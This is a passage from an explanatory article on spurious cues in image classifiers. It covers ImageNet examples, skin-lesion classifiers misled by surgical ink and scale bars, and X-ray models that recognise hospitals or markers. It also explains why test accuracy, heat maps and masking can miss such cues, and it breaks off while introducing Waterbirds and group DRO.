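Other large datasets did not bring further gains. EVA-G CLIP, a very large model and the most accurate one tested (89.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures), reached 0.919. A ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on two billion captioned images reached 0.879, less than the version pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the larger dataset labels the cue as a class of its own. However, networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k still had a low AUC for "flagpole", even though that dataset has separate classes for "flag" and "flagpole".

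### Is the list of labels to blame?

One objection to these results is that the standard ImageNet class list has no correct label for a feeder, so "hummingbird" is a sensible guess. This objection applies to much of the test set. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that most of the cues in Spurious ImageNet are like the feeder rather than the water jet, which fireboats share with fountains.

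An extra label can make a large difference in the invented classifier from the start. If it also had a class called "bird feeder", with a weight of 6 for the feeder and 0 for everything else, a feeder alone would give logits of 4, 1, 1 and 6 for "hummingbird", "bee", "vase" and "bird feeder". The probability of "hummingbird" would fall from 91% to 12%, although the feeder would still add 4 to its logit.

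ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B kept at least three quarters of their improvement from ImageNet-21k after fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 classes removed the extra labels. The improvement should have disappeared if it depended only on having those labels. Training on ImageNet-21k apparently also changed what the networks learned, perhaps because the dataset includes images of feeders without birds.

The pictures of bees on feeders are more direct evidence against the objection, because all four networks had the correct label available and still predicted "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues show only two such pictures, but they describe many fountains that networks label "fireboat", which is the same kind of error. Even networks that have labels for feeders and flags score below 1. The short list of labels therefore makes these errors more likely but doesn't fully explain them.

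### Small and off-centre objects

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) built the dataset *Hard ImageNet* from the 15 classes in which workers had called all five neurons spurious, including "ski", "snorkel", "seat belt", "balance beam", "volleyball" and the space bar of a keyboard. They had workers outline the objects in almost 20,000 pictures, then used the outlines to remove the object and check whether a network still reported it. They painted the object grey, painted a whole rectangle around it grey, or covered the rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the picture.

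DeiT, a small vision transformer, still gave the original label more than half the time with each method, although it had 1,000 labels to choose from. This was several times the rate for a comparison set of more typical classes, such as birds and ships. The researchers also gave DeiT and a ResNet50 a new last layer that chose among only the 15 classes, where guessing would be right about 7% of the time:

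| Picture | DeiT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object painted grey | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Rectangle painted grey | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Rectangle covered with background | 81.2% | 67.4% |

The scores hardly differ between pictures where the object is a grey silhouette, which still reveals its shape, and pictures where a rectangle hides it completely. Most of the correct answers on unaltered pictures therefore didn't require the object, at least when the choice was this easy.

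Moayeri and colleagues attribute this partly to how people photograph these objects. The objects are smaller and further from the centre than those in the comparison set, and they often appear with something larger, such as the other keys around a space bar. Classifiers also usually receive only the central part of a test photograph, and this crop sometimes removes the object. The network can then predict the correct label only from cues. Size and position don't explain every case. Howler monkeys are fairly large and central in their photographs, but they usually appear among dense leaves and branches.

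Fatima and colleagues removed the object from ImageNet validation images, filled the gap, and measured how often a ConvNeXt-Base still gave the original label. Across the whole of ImageNet, images from classes with small or off-centre objects tended to keep their label more often, although the correlation was weak.

In their dataset of pasted objects, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they also moved each object from the centre to the top right corner. For a harder version, they took backgrounds from classes that the network often recognised with the object removed, such as "snorkel" and "geyser". They pasted in objects from ten classes that it rarely recognised that way, mostly breeds of dog. ConvNeXt-Base named the pasted object correctly in these shares of pictures:

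| Background | Small object, centre | Small object, corner | Large object, centre | Large object, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 60% | 50% | 80% | 77% |
| Random | 20% | 15% | 67% | 61% |
| Strong cues for another class | 8% | 1% | 45% | 17% |

Small objects filled a sixteenth of the picture and large ones a quarter. Size mattered more than position in most comparisons, but with strong cues in the background, moving even a large object to the corner cut accuracy from 45% to 17%. Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, so it doesn't measure how often the network predicted the class the background came from.

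Training with heavily altered images, a common way to improve accuracy, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76% to 80% but lowered its accuracy on large objects in the corner of a random background from 47% to 36%. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures for each object size, position and background worked much better, raising accuracy on small objects against random backgrounds from roughly 10% to 54%. But the fine-tuned network had trained on pasted rectangles like those in the test, and may partly have learned to detect them.

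## Do medical image classifiers make the same errors?

Medical classifiers also make this kind of error, and experiments on skin cancer have measured it more directly than most work on ImageNet. In one experiment, a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe mistook 17 of 107 harmless moles for melanoma. When the skin around the same moles was marked with surgical ink, it mistook 58. The ink corresponds to the bird feeder, and a harmless mole with ink around it is a cue-only image.

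### Ink around harmless moles

The experiment comes from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). Surgeons mark skin with a dye called gentian violet. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without the dye, using a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. They also cropped the ink out of images by hand. The classifier, a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 images, gave each lesion a probability of being a melanoma.

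Doctors judge such a test by its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detects, and its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly clears. If ten patients have harmless moles and the classifier clears eight of them, its specificity is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%. Patients with melanoma don't affect either figure. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | False positive rate |
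|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |

At least 41 moles that were classified correctly without ink became false positives when ink was present. The comparison used the same moles with and without ink, so the difference can't be due to one group having harder moles. Cropping the images gave fewer false positives than leaving the skin unmarked, so cropping must do more than remove ink. For example, it also removes other surroundings and may make the lesion fill more of the picture.

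The AUC, which here measures how well the classifier ranks melanomas above harmless moles, fell from 0.969 to 0.922, much less than the specificity did. Like the network that labelled handwriting "quill", the classifier can have a high AUC and still produce many false positives. The AUC could fall further in a clinic where only some lesions have ink, because a marked mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

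False positives matter more where melanoma is rare. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 lesions, of which 10 are melanomas. At the measured rates, the classifier would flag about 157 of the 990 harmless lesions if none had ink, and about 537 if all did.

Heat maps also highlighted the ink, though the paired photographs are stronger evidence. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas, in which case the classifier would have learned to use it as a cue.

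### The ruler story

A better-known story is that a classifier treated rulers as a sign of cancer. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist, helped train it on about 129,000 images of skin lesions. In 2017 he told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tended to measure only lesions that worried them, so images with rulers were more likely to show cancer. He repeated the point in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* (2018).

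The source for the ruler story in the scientific literature is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a short article by Narla, Kuprel, Novoa and colleagues. It reports, without giving figures, that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". Later versions of the story claim more than this tendency. The blogger Alex (2023), in *AI and the ruler*, quotes one in which the ruler had become the most influential thing the model looked for.

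Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added scale bars from six sources to images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a scale bar, the classifier produced 13 false positives, a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six scale bars each increased the number of false positives, to between 60 and 107, which lowered specificity to between 43.9% and 0%.

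At 0% specificity, the product classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. It still missed at least one real melanoma, since sensitivity never rose above 95.7% with any scale bar. The other two scale bars did not significantly reduce specificity, which suggests that the network responded to particular designs and not to scale bars in general.

Cues can also make a classifier more likely to miss a cancer. According to *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025), plasters in skin images appear mostly beside harmless lesions, and models have learned to associate plasters with a harmless result.

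### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Studies of chest X-rays have mostly measured how much accuracy a classifier loses at a new hospital, which is less direct evidence of false positives. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A classifier trained on the first two sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

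Much of the 0.931 AUC could have come from recognising the hospital. Across the two sources, about 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly in about 73% of cases (0.915 × 0.80). In about another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The program's AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

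The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, both below its result in Indiana. It therefore classified Indiana's X-rays at least as well as those from the hospitals where it had trained. Combining the two hospitals' images had inflated the first score. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the first two sources. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changed how the cases were divided:

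| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the more the networks gained from it on familiar hospitals, and the gain vanished in Indiana.

To find out which image features revealed the hospital, the researchers trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but other parts of the image also revealed the source. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence,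 perhaps because hospitals process and compress their images differently.

These results show that networks can recognise a hospital and that pneumonia detectors benefit from doing so. They don't directly show that the token causes false positives. Testing that would require adding a Mount Sinai token to a healthy patient's X-ray and checking the diagnosis.

### COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee came closer to such a test in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors, which took their positive and negative training images from different sources. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from an NIH collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the collections,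 such as the style of the lettering, could therefore predict the label perfectly.

The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region, also did much worse on the first set. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image.

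DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues using heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

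Finally, they edited images by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the negative image's logit for COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. An increase that large would raise a probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 91%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the logit more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the logit by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700.

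These edits show that a marker can push a healthy patient's image strongly towards a false positive. But because they involve individual images, they can't show how often such errors occur, unlike the skin experiments. The loss of performance in Spain is even weaker evidence, because it includes missed cases and isn't linked to a specific cue.

Accuracy can also fall between datasets from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution, collected over overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

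Another way to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue is to cover the cue. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes networks trained to find abnormalities in bone X-rays. A radiologist examined 500 heat maps and found that 89% focused on the text labels in the image. Training with the labels covered raised the AUC slightly, from 0.844 to 0.857. A network trained on the labels alone reached 0.638, so the labels contained some information about the diagnosis.

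### Why medical images contain so many cues

Many of these cues are traces of a clinician's earlier judgement. A dermatologist measures a mole with a ruler because it looks suspicious, and a surgeon marks skin with ink before an operation. Hospital staff use a portable X-ray machine when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department. Clinicians are often right, so the ruler, the ink and the type of scanner are correlated with disease.

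This happens even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues noticed the differences only when they later looked through the images.

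A spurious cue may predict a disease at every hospital and still be of little use to doctors. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. A network that relies on the drain could do well on X-rays of treated patients but miss the condition in untreated emergency patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Developers often shrink X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels to suit networks designed for ordinary photographs. This can add to the problem by erasing small signs of disease while leaving a large marker visible. The marker is then the more available feature in Hermann and colleagues' sense. When a disease is new or rare, researchers may also have to collect positive images wherever they can find them, as the developers of the COVID-19 detectors did.

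Better data collection can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in four COVID-19 collections. Either was enough in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was enough in the other three, which medical professionals curated. Those three may still contain other cues, such as markers.

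### Audits of 2025 and 2026

In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues hid the medically relevant parts of chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. Every network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, still did better than chance. Like removing the object from an ImageNet photograph, this test shows that the rest of the image contains usable information, but it doesn't measure how many healthy patients would get a false diagnosis.

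*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites spurious cues as a major reason researchers had produced so few clinically usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), a review, still warns about cues from lettering, chest drains and portable scans.

Developers train medical foundation models on large collections and then adapt them to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a set of tools for detecting cues in such models, warns that a cue learned in the first stage can carry over to every task built on it. Tests of overall accuracy don't show whether this happens. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (June 2026) reports that a foundation model diagnosed skin lesions as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience, but less well than dermatologists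 with more than ten. The comparison used images chosen to reflect everyday practice but did not isolate the effect of ink or rulers.

All of these measurements come from research studies. The two skin experiments show that approved classifiers can produce many false positives when an image contains ink or a scale bar. The rate in clinics would also depend on how often staff submit such images and whether a doctor overrules the result. Both research teams advise keeping the cue out of images meant for the classifier, although Winkler and colleagues make an exception for software with specific measures to counteract scale bars.

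## Why do test scores and heat maps miss unsuspected cues?

A clinic can keep ink and scale bars out of its images only if someone knows that the classifier reacts to them. Developers who don't know usually measure accuracy on test images and look at heat maps to see which parts of an image led to a prediction. Either check can miss a cue that nobody suspects.

### Why test accuracy hardly changes

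Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so feeders accompany hummingbirds in both. Every ImageNet test photograph also has one of 1,000 labels, and none of these is for feeders. The test set is therefore unlikely to include a feeder without a hummingbird unless the photograph also shows another listed object, such as a bee.

Take two invented classifiers, one that uses the feeder as a cue and one that ignores it. Both label the same 50,000 test photographs, 50 from each class:

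| Test photographs | Number | Correct with the cue | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Other listed object at a feeder | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Everything else | 49,945 | 39,954 | 39,954 |
| Total | 50,000 | 40,000 | 40,001 |

The first classifier mislabels four of the five cue-only photographs, but its accuracy is 80.000%, compared with 80.002% for the other. The cue also helps it label three photographs in which the bird is hard to see. Without the five cue-only photographs, it would label three more photographs correctly than the other, and a developer who chose by test accuracy would pick the faulty classifier.

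Test scores also failed to reveal a spurious cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network that had first trained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small patches and adds them up with learned weights. The network scored 81.6 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5 on a measure of how well each ranked pictures with a horse above pictures without one. Despite the similar scores, heat maps showed that the Fisher vector classifier was relying on a copyright tag in the corner of some horse pictures.

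### How heat maps work

The simplest heat maps use the gradient of a class's logit, f_c, with respect to each pixel value:

|∂f_c / ∂x_i|

This measures how much the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. Several methods refine it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, often all black, and adds up the gradients along the way to the real image:

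(x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x_i dα

Grad-CAM, from 2017, works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each channel k of that layer has a coarse map, A_k, of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the logit's gradient over all positions in the map to get a weight, α_k, then computes

max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k)

and stretches the result over the photograph. In a standard ResNet-50 the map has only 7 × 7 cells, so it can point to a feeder but not to a small part of one.

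Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. If z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, then neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes 3 back to the first and 1 back to the second. At the end, the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

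Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input changed, while relevance measures how much each input contributed to the output. For a photograph of a feeder with no bird, the gradients of the invented hummingbird classifier described at the start are its weights, which are 3 for the beak, 2 for the feathers and 4 for the feeder. The relevances are 0, 0 and 4. With a network that played the video game Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, because moving the ball there would have changed the network's output most.

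Even an accurate heat map shows only where the evidence was. A highlighted feeder could have mattered because of its red colour, its shiny plastic or its flower-shaped parts. The map also doesn't show whether the region was enough to produce the label. For the same photograph, a relevance map for "vase" would attribute the entire score to the feeder, yet the feeder alone gives "vase" a probability of only 4.5%.

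### The horse and the copyright tag

For some horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, over the tag. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures had such a tag, and the problem had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When the researchers removed the tag from one picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". The car picture is a cue-only image, so this confirms that the tag is a harmful cue.

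Checking heat maps one at a time takes too long for a large collection, so the researchers also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
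4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many groups are clearly separate, and show those groups to a person.

For "horse", this produced four groups. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the remaining two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

The method also found an unsuspected cue, this time in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used the padding.

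This is good evidence that sorting heat maps can reveal an unknown cue. However, the tag and the padding always appear in about the same place, which makes their heat maps easy to group. A feeder can be anywhere in a photograph, so its maps may not form a group. A person still has to work out what the maps in a group have in common.

### Planted cues that the inspector doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on networks whose spurious cues they had planted. The networks estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or sorted dogs into ten breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always accompanied one class, such as "pre-puberty".

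To confirm that a network used the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classified the network as using the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. This test is stricter than measuring the rise in probability, as Yang and colleagues did, because it counts false positives.

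They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. Three comparisons simulate different situations:

- *Known cue:* the cue-using network's map for an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the method finds a cue when the inspector has the right image.
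- *Cause for concern:* maps from the cue-using and normal networks for images without the cue. A high value means that nothing in the map would warn an inspector who had only such images.
- *False alarm:* maps from the two networks for images with the cue. A high value means that the method may blame the cue even when the network ignores it.

The ranges below cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on the hand X-rays:

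| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The methods could locate the tag when it was in the image and did similarly on the stripes, but they largely failed on the blur. A blurred background has no outline for a heat map to highlight. The appendix also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same known-cue comparison on blurred images, so the low figures for blur are less certain than those for the tag.

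Heat maps also highlighted tags that a network did not use. For dog breeds, the similarity between the integrated gradients map and the ideal map was 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown cue. The "cause for concern" values support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests, because the two networks' maps for untagged hand X-rays did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an inspector normally has just one network and no clean copy to compare it with, and a difference between maps of an untagged X-ray wouldn't identify the tag as the cue.

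The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept-based method that measures how strongly a class depends on something the user supplies, such as a set of images with hospital tags. When they tested for each cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for medically relevant parts of the hand, the results looked alike for normal networks and networks that used a cue. A related method, ACE, finds concepts by cutting images into segments, but it separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples they tried.

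The other type uses influence functions to find the training images that most affected a prediction. For a tagged test image, more of these training images were tagged if the network relied on the tag. But an inspector would have to start with a tagged image and notice the pattern.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and these are the median ratings:

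| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Cue-using network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Cue-using network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation gave the cue-using network a median rating of 3 instead of 4. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it below the normal network, so the explanations had some effect. But a 3 is neutral, and a developer could easily release the classifier anyway. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave it a clearly negative rating.

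*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the inspector doesn't know the cue.

Heat maps miss unsuspected cues mainly because they can highlight a cue only in an image that contains it. To confirm a suspicion, an inspector needs such an image and a heat map for the class linked to the cue. About 70% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures contain no feeder. In the rest, the map may highlight both the bird and the feeder, and an inspector who isn't looking for spurious cues could mistake the feeder for harmless context.

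### Testing by removing part of the image

A more direct test is to remove the suspected cue and see whether the prediction changes. This test can miss a cue even when the network responds exactly as intended. The invented classifier gives the label "hummingbird" a probability of 99.95% when a hummingbird is at a feeder, and 99.1% when the feeder is removed, because the bird alone is enough. The drop of less than one point makes the feeder look unimportant, although a feeder with no bird still gets 91%.

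Another problem is that most real networks can't ignore part of an image. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so when researchers remove a region, they usually fill it with black, grey, noise or blur. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the filling itself affects a network's predictions. When they blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly classified the images as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". In one example, it stopped classifying a flatworm correctly whether they removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. Once a quarter of an image was black, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to the original object.

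This also affects heat maps that depend on masking. LIME hides many combinations of regions and uses the results to estimate how much each region contributes. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours for filling the hidden regions and compared the regions it ranked highest. For the ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed barely more than random rankings would. Removing LIME's top regions changed the ResNet's answers no faster than removing randomly chosen regions did.

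Comparing the cue with random regions of the same size helps to separate the effect of the cue from that of the filling. DeGrave and colleagues did this on X-rays by swapping 1,000 random patches as well as the markers. Photographs that naturally show the cue without the object need no filling, but someone has to find them.

Jain and colleagues describe two other remedies. One is to train the network on images with half the patches missing, which made LIME's results for the ResNet more meaningful. But this produces a new network, which may not rely on the same cues as the original. The other is to use a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can process any number of them, so researchers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this with the flatworm image, the transformer classified it as "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

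### Looking for influential tokens outside the object

In April 2026, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned this property into a search for cues that nobody has to name beforehand. Their networks divide an image into 196 tokens. The method removes one token at a time and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls. It then compares the most influential token outside a box around the object with the most influential one inside:

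score = (largest fall outside the box) / (largest fall inside the box)

If removing one background token lowers the confidence by 6 points, and removing any token inside the box lowers it by at most 3, the score is 2. Scores above 1 suggest that the network relies on something outside the object.

Kang and colleagues applied this to the ImageNet validation photographs, leaving out 11,221 whose box covered almost the whole image. They compared three transformers with the same design but different training. In the 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for a network trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE were first trained without labels. For photographs that at least one network misclassified, the averages rose to between 0.83 and 0.94.

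Among the correctly classified photographs, the classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest scores for all three networks. Earlier work had linked the first two to strong cues, so their high scores suggest that the method works. The method also flagged photographs in which the influential tokens covered a watermark. After examining several hundred high-scoring photographs, Kang and colleagues attributed many of the scores to people or other secondary objects, very small objects, nearly identical classes and badly drawn boxes. A badly drawn box can raise the score even if the network is using the object.

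The method requires knowing where the object is rather than what the cue is. Its scores have been hard to check because large collections rarely have labels for true spurious cues. The researchers compared the scores with a test that adds noise to the object or the background. On 4,375 images, the two agreed about which region mattered more in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the network and the type of score. Agreement with Grad-CAM was poor, as scores based on its maps had a correlation of at most 0.33 with the token scores. For the network trained with labels, removing the 20 tokens that Grad-CAM rated highest lowered confidence by 11 points on average, compared with 20 points for the tokens chosen by the new method.

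Removing one token may also have little effect if neighbouring tokens show the same cue, as with a large area of water. Every photograph in the test contains an object from the class list, so a high score is reason to suspect a cue but doesn't show that the cue alone would produce the label.

### Searching inside the network

Sparse autoencoders could help an inspector find cues without knowing where the object is. The autoencoder separates out features, and the inspector looks at the images that most activate each one. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this method recovered known kinds of objects and animal parts from DINOv3 and other image models without labels for those concepts. The paper did not test the method on spurious cues.

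*BlueGlass* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in images, and examined the 64 examples that activated each feature most strongly. One feature responded to hands, and for its examples the network sometimes predicted "knife" or "cell phone" when the object was unclear or absent. A hand often appears with these objects, like the arm in the dumbbell images. These few examples don't show how often hands cause the error.

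In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) automated more of the search. They used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but also learn how features in earlier layers contribute to later ones. For each class, the method picks the feature with the most influence on the logit, then looks for earlier features that are strongly connected to it but rarely active in photographs of the class. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged a bird-feeder feature for "hummingbird" and a graffiti feature for "freight car".

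Chen and colleagues did not tell the method what to look for, but they show only two classes, and Neuhaus and colleagues had already found the cues in both. The rule could also miss some of the strongest cues, because it treats features that are both strongly connected and frequently present as causal. If nearly every photograph of a puck shows an ice rink, a rink feature would be active in most of them, and the method would classify it as a genuine feature of the class.

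A separate test supports the claim that the connections affect the network's predictions. Replacing the ten most important features for a class with their average values lowered the transformer's accuracy from 70% to 44%, while doing the same to random features lowered it only to 66%. A person still has to interpret the features, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs don't fully capture cause and effect.

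UNBOX and DEXTER, which describe a classifier's preferences in words, don't require a person to suggest a cue first either. But DEXTER's tests included classes whose main features people had already marked as spurious. Success on such classes shows that a tool can recover a known cue. It is harder to check whether a tool has found a cue that everybody else missed.

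## Why is a learned cue hard to remove?

A learned cue can be hard to remove even after a developer has found it. Adversarial training can increase a classifier's reliance on backgrounds, and weight decay weakened but did not remove the rare cues that researchers planted. Most other methods need information about which images contain the cue. They differ mainly in how many cue labels they need, from one for every training image to none.

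### With a cue label for every image

The most widely used test of these methods is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

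A landbird over water is a cue-only image for "waterbird" because it contains the water but no waterbird. But every picture contains a bird, so the test can't show how a classifier would label an empty lake.

The kind of bird and the background together define four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

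min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

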